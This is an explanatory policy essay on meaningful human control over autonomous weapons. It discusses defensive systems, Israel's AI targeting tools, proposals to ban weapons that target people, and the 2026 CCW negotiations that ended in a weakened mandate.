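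According to the FAQ, it is not enough for an operator "merely to flip a switch" to turn a weapon on. But Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". No one selects each target for these systems. The campaign accepts them because they work within tight limits in relatively controlled surroundings, fire at munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them.

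The override is the weakest of these reasons. *Losing Humanity* had itself quoted the defence analyst P. W. Singer on C-RAM, an American system that uses a land-based Phalanx to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Singer wrote that its operator has only half a second to veto the machine's decision, and that few operators are willing to challenge it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports that someone at a 2016 expert meeting asked whether such systems leave time for human intervention. One speaker replied that C-RAM operates only for limited periods, which is a sensible safeguard but does not show that an operator has time to intervene while it is running.

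These systems rely more on other safeguards than on human supervision. C-RAM's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to determine where the gun may fire. Its rounds self-destruct if they miss. A speaker at the meeting said that no incident of civilian harm had been reported in 11 years. Iron Dome, by contrast, had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Still, the case for accepting these systems rests mostly on what they shoot at and where, since a human supervisor can do little within half a second.

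At the same meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that co-founded the campaign, explained how much one decision might cover. Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Moyes accepted that a single attack can involve many strikes on many objects, but he argued that it needs boundaries in space, time or concept. Otherwise, a commander could approve a large operation as broadly worthwhile without anyone checking whether the strikes within it were lawful. He argued that a machine must not go on from one attack to another without a new human legal judgment.

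Moyes worried most that autonomous weapons would stretch the meaning of "attack". If armies came to treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, they could claim to have exercised human judgment over it while knowing almost nothing about any particular strike. Because the weapons could weaken the tests that reviewers apply in this way, he thought national legal reviews of new weapons were not enough.

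Moyes gave the example of a weapon striking the individual vehicles of a group. This might be reasonable if the commander knew the bounded area the vehicles were in. As the area grows, she understands less of it, and at some point her legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Moyes did not say where that point is, and he thought existing law does not settle the question.

### Two releases of one munition

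An invented example shows how the components work together. A munition circles over farmland and fires small warheads at any vehicle whose heat and shape match a tank's. A commander releases it over 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes, and on another day releases the same model over 400 square kilometres for 12 hours.

| Component | 4 km² for 20 minutes | 400 km² for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | Live pictures of every road and farm | A map and yesterday's pictures of the main roads |
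| Knowledge of the weapon | She has read the test results | The same |
| Time to deliberate | An hour before release | The same |
| Predictability and reliability | Tested in daylight over open fields | Will also meet darkness, woods and villages |
| Information sent back | Continuous video | Video stops behind the hills |
| Intervention | She can call it off at any time | Only while the radio link works |
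| Delay between assessment and force | At most 20 minutes after release | Up to 12 hours after release |
| Types of target | Tanks | Tanks |

The munition is the same but is now less predictable because it encounters conditions its testers did not try. The commander understands the weapon equally well and thinks for just as long both times, so the releases do not differ on these two components.

Area and duration matter so much because their effects multiply. As a rough example, suppose that a bus or tractor the munition would mistake for a tank turns up, on average, once a day in every 100 square kilometres. The short release then has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of encountering one. The long release would encounter about two on average, because it covers 100 times the area for 36 times as long, which makes the exposure 3,600 times greater.

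The first release would probably satisfy the 2019 outline, although nobody approves each tank. The second looks very much like flipping a switch. A release over 40 square kilometres for two hours, with a 1 in 30 chance of such an encounter, would be much harder to classify, and the outline contains no threshold for deciding. A single threshold would not suit every place because, as Moyes pointed out, a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land.

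### Approving every target in seconds

Suppose the munition now shows the operator a picture of each vehicle and waits for her approval, but she has three seconds to respond and the next picture follows immediately. A human has approved every target, but she has had no time to look for a bus behind the tank or consider whether the strike is worth the risk. She lacks what the 2019 outline calls "sufficient time for deliberation". Moyes would not call this control either. He argued that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, without real awareness, is not control in any substantive sense.

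More time would not entirely solve the problem. *Losing Humanity* warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. An operator who has seen the software identify 50 tanks correctly will probably not study the next picture closely.

Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza has made this a practical question. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined Lavender, which scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and The Gospel, which lists buildings to attack. It concluded that neither is an autonomous weapon, because a human separately decides on and carries out each attack, but that both present similar problems. Users cannot check how the software reached its results, which look more neutral and accurate than they are. Israeli officers have said that the tools produce as many targets in days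 as the military used to find in a year, which adds to the pressure to approve targets quickly.

According to media reports cited by IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, the human check was perfunctory and took less than a minute. The Israeli military disputes this. An intelligence official in the NZ Herald said an officer must sign off on any recommendation. The military also said the tools had reduced collateral damage. Both accounts could be partly true, because an officer could sign off without checking carefully. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, draws on a Palestinian submission to the UN to distinguish meaningful human control from "nominal human input".

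Lavender also makes the idea of individual approval less clear. Officers reportedly set the score above which the military can mark a person as a target. That is close to approving a class of people, even if someone later approves each strike. Humans also remain responsible for that choice. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made this point about the tools' use in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, saying "those are human decisions".

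The 2019 outline would deal only indirectly with software that lists targets for an officer to choose from. Its positive obligations apply to weapons whose sensors determine the target, so an army could argue that they do not cover such lists. The general obligation applies to any use of force, and an officer who approves names without enough understanding or time would have trouble satisfying it. But a government accused of breaking that obligation would need to know what "meaningful" human control requires.

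### Whether the standard is too vague

Critics say that "meaningful human control" is too abstract to be a legal standard. The FAQ replies that law often relies on such terms. Command responsibility, for instance, depends on a commander's "effective command and control" over subordinates, and Canada's principles for its dealings with Indigenous peoples use "meaningful" to describe proper engagement. Courts, legal commentaries and government practice clarify such terms over time.

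This answers the claim that a treaty cannot use a broad term, but commanders would need to know what the term requires before they release a munition, and courts interpret command responsibility after something has gone wrong. Companies would also need to know before they build a weapon, because the treaty would prohibit developing and producing some weapons as well as using them.

Moyes also replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states defined the necessary human control. He offered his phrase as a way to organise negotiations, not as their result. Two American examples support his point. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) complained that the revised directive had missed a chance to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment". A bill before the US Senate in 2026 would write human judgment into law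 without specifying what it would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The components make the campaign's standard more specific than either American text about what a human needs to know and be able to do, but the outline gives no way to weigh one component against another. For example, it gives no basis for judging a government's claim that an excellent video link makes up for a very large area, or that a short flight makes up for having no link. Negotiators could set maximum areas and durations, but they would need different figures for the open sea, farmland and a town.

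## The proposed ban on targeting people and how governments have responded

In its 2019 outline, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested that a treaty "could" also prohibit weapons that select and engage human beings, "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". If the aircraft over the valley targeted soldiers instead of tanks, such a treaty would make it illegal even if the commander had studied every field and limited the flight to ten minutes.

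The outline uses the cautious "could" for a ban on targeting people, but "should" for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. By April 2025 at the latest, the option had become a demand. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, *A Hazard to Human Rights* called for a treaty prohibiting weapons that operate without such control or that target people. The idea already had support well beyond the campaign, since in May 2021 the ICRC had recommended ruling out the use of autonomous weapons against people.

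### People as sensor data

The outline refers readers to "Target Profiles", Richard Moyes's August 2019 paper for Article 36, for the reasoning. A target profile is only a proxy for the intended target, and other things may also match it. For example, an anti-vehicle mine's profile may be little more than a certain weight pressing on a plate, which could come from a bus or a tank.

The outline gives weight, heat and sound as examples of data that could represent people. According to the outline, killing or injuring people based on such data violates their dignity and would "dehumanize violence".

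Lawful human targets are also harder to identify in practice than tanks. A tank's shape is a good indication that it is a lawful target, since hardly any civilians drive tanks, but a warm body 1.7 metres tall might be a rifleman, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. The law distinguishes between these people by their role and conduct, which cannot be determined from their temperature or weight.

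Even a good sensor can pick out as many civilians as fighters when most people nearby are civilians. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters. A weapon that recognises 19 of them and mistakes 2% of the civilians for fighters would pick out 19 fighters and about 20 civilians.

Engineers could narrow the profile by adding signs such as adult height, a male walk or a long object in the hands. That raises the outline's other concern, that weapons might "deliberately or unintentionally" target groups through indicators related to age, gender or other social identities. A weapon programmed to target men of fighting age would be more likely to select any man in a village than any woman. Software trained on pictures of past targets could learn the same bias from clothing without anyone intending it. But this argument alone would justify banning only discriminatory profiles, not all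 targeting of people.

The wider ban would require a human to determine whom the weapon attacks. A commander may approve a class of objects, such as tanks, if she keeps the attack within suitable limits, but she may not approve a class of people. Approving one bounded attack is also not enough if sensors then pick out the individuals. This requirement is close to target-by-target approval but looser, because it would still allow a gunner to shell a trench.

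### A sentry gun and a crewed truck

*Losing Humanity* described a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-1, which detected people near the border with North Korea by their heat and movement. A person had to give the command to fire, though the gun reportedly also had an automatic mode.

The ban would apply most clearly to a gun like this firing on its own, even if the border strip were fenced and empty of civilians or a guard could stop the gun at any time. The campaign tolerates the Phalanx gun partly because it has similar safeguards, but Phalanx fires at missiles rather than people.

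If a soldier looks through the gun's camera, decides that the figure is an attacker and fires, the weapon is outside the treaty's scope, because a human has determined the target and the sensors have only indicated where to look. If she has only two seconds to look, the ban would not help, and any protection would have to come from the treaty's general obligation to maintain meaningful human control.

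A gun that has both an automatic mode and one requiring human approval is harder to classify. The outline's ban covers weapons that are problematic "by their nature, rather than their manner of use", which leaves it unclear whether such a gun is illegal while its automatic mode is off. If it is legal, an army can buy thousands of them and turn on the automatic mode when war comes, but banning it would mean forbidding a gun that may differ from a permitted one only in its software.

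The ban would not apply to a weapon that recognises army trucks by their shape and engine heat, even if it struck one with a driver and six soldiers inside, because the target is the truck. The Mine Ban Treaty draws a similar line, outlawing mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. The line is workable, but the dignity argument does not explain it well. Sensor data would lead to the driver's death just as it would to the death of someone in front of the sentry gun, and no human would have considered the worth of either.

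Supporters can reply that the weapon never classified the driver as a target, and that soldiers can get away from a truck but not from their own body heat. This reply is weaker for smaller vehicles. The rider makes up much of what a sensor detects of a moving motorcycle, so an army could label a profile "light vehicle" and use it to target individuals. According to Edwards's summary, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice". The words "in practice" could cover this case.

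### Lawful targets and more precise weapons

One objection to the ban is that soldiers are lawful targets. An army may shell sleeping enemy troops, so it seems odd to forbid a machine from shooting a soldier who is awake and armed.

The campaign can accept that soldiers are lawful targets and still seek a ban, because governments have banned weapons before for the way they harm combatants. In 1995, for example, a CCW protocol outlawed lasers designed to blind. The law also gives a reason to treat soldiers differently from tanks, because a weapon would have to notice immediately when a soldier surrendered or collapsed from a wound. This is a strong argument against today's sensors, but not against a future weapon that recognised surrender better than frightened infantrymen do.

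Governments that fear an invasion may object for another reason. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions recent European withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty over Russian threats. A state that wants mines back to defend a long border with few troops would probably want automatic sentry guns too, and could argue that a gun its owner can switch off is better than a mine left in the ground for decades. It probably is better, but it could still shoot people fleeing a war, who often cross borders at night and away from official crossings.

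The most serious objection is that the ban could forbid the more precise of two weapons. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, the United States argued that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". Suppose a sniper is firing from a block of flats and the enemy is jamming radio signals. An army could send in a small drone that searches the rooms for someone holding a rifle, or it could shell the building. The ban would forbid only the drone, even if families were living downstairs.

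Several replies make the problem smaller. The strongest examples of autonomy protecting civilians are systems such as rocket defences, which fire at objects, so the ban would not cover them. A pilot may be able to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Or an operator may select the sniper on a screen before the signal fails and let the drone follow only him. The ban should not apply in that case, because a human chose the target.

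In the remaining cases, the drone has to find the sniper by itself and the alternative is heavier fire. Such cases will occur, and supporters have to accept that the ban might sometimes lead to more civilian deaths. The campaign's best answer is that armies given an exception for careful searches would also use it for careless ones. The outline adds that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce, but clear wording helps much less when a software update can change a weapon's category.

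### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC is not a member of the campaign, and governments give its position particular weight because of its recognised role under the Geneva Conventions. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The phrase "designed or used" covers the dual-mode sentry gun better than the outline does, because switching on the automatic mode would be illegal whatever the gun's original purpose. The word "directly" suggests that the crewed truck would remain a permissible target.

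The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under the laws of war, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature. A bridge may become one because of its location, and a baker's van because it is carrying ammunition. A sensor may recognise a tank, but it cannot detect from a van's outline whether there is ammunition inside. The restriction would therefore limit which target classes a commander could approve, excluding the van even when attacking it was lawful. This is more specific than the 2019 outline, which mentions limits on types of target but does not list any.

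### What the CCW draft requires

Since 2024, a CCW group of governmental experts under a Dutch chair had been drafting elements of a possible instrument. The standard in this draft, known as the rolling text, was "context appropriate human judgment and control", which Al-Monitor describes as a measure to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war.

The phrase does not specify what the human has to judge. "Context appropriate" could mean approving each strike in a town and a whole class of targets at sea. A paragraph of the draft that the ICRC (2026) singled out for praise in August came closer to a standard for individual attacks. It prohibited using a weapon if its effects "in attack" could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. A commander could meet that test for a weapon operating for half an hour over a valley she had studied, but could hardly meet it for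 one operating for a week over a province. The test still does not require a human to decide on each attack, let alone approve every target.

The campaign and Human Rights Watch broadly liked the draft. *Stop Killer Robots' Statement on Box V (2026)*, delivered in March, urged governments to keep everything in the draft related to meaningful human control. In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) had objected to the deletion of a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. By August, according to the ICRC, the draft again contained requirements of that kind. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Docherty welcomed the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations.

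The August draft did not ban targeting people. The ICRC listed that ban among the elements that governments would have to add.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a session that weakened the text. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in a South Korean weekly, reported that wording on human control and protection had dropped out. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said the remaining references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control". On that reading, the report adds nothing to commanders' existing duties when they plan an attack. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress governments had made.

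The report's definition of the weapons also changed. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, defined an autonomous weapon as one that could "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In the September version, the weapon must engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Read literally, this excludes a gun built only to wound people, which the campaign's ban would cover. It includes a weapon that kills a truck's crew, which the campaign's ban on targeting people would not cover.

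The new phrase may exclude less than it seems to. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that basing the definition on what a system is "capable" of widens it considerably. Sari adds that it could apply to changing networks in which one sensor spots a target, software elsewhere analyses the data and a separate weapon fires. Governments might then be unable to say in advance which equipment belongs to an autonomous weapon.

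### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States wanted the expert group to spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. It argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster.

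A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is useful because it follows the changes in wording:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
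|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

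The conference adopted the last version of the mandate on Saturday 21 November. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows but can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The campaign wants the same division into prohibitions and regulations, but the mandate no longer commits states to either. Because the work proceeds by consensus, any party can still block a rule on human control or a ban on targeting people.

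Russia did most to weaken the mandate. It held up the agenda on the first day, and by Løvold's account it was still objecting to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" after the majority had given up a guaranteed treaty. The United States also opposed binding rules, but diplomats described it as looking for a compromise, while they accused Russia of filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

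Stop Killer Robots counts only about a dozen opponents of a binding treaty worldwide, including Israel, Russia and the United States. Türkiye belongs on the list too, since it said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a treaty. The position of Britain, France and Germany is less clear. Bot Mutiny lists them, along with Japan and South Korea, among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also reports that European and NATO states were willing to accept a new protocol.

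The number of supporters depends on what counts as support. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project, counted 130 states that had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument and 76 that would negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Some of the 76 had not explicitly asked for a binding treaty. Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, about 55% of all CCW parties. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots put support for a binding instrument at 98 states in the title of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. None of these figures shows how many governments would ban targeting people.

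Opponents of a binding instrument are more prominent in the meetings than in the overall count of countries. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Russia spoke more often than any other country.

Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "a watered-down mandate that fails to chart a clear path" to a binding instrument. Verity Coyle, Human Rights Watch's deputy director for arms, found it "disappointing" and said the technology was "racing ahead". According to Bot Mutiny, Docherty dismissed the American request for five years, saying governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see it less positively.

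Løvold concludes that governments serious about new rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty negotiated elsewhere, so it could include the ban on targeting people. But it would bind them only if they joined.
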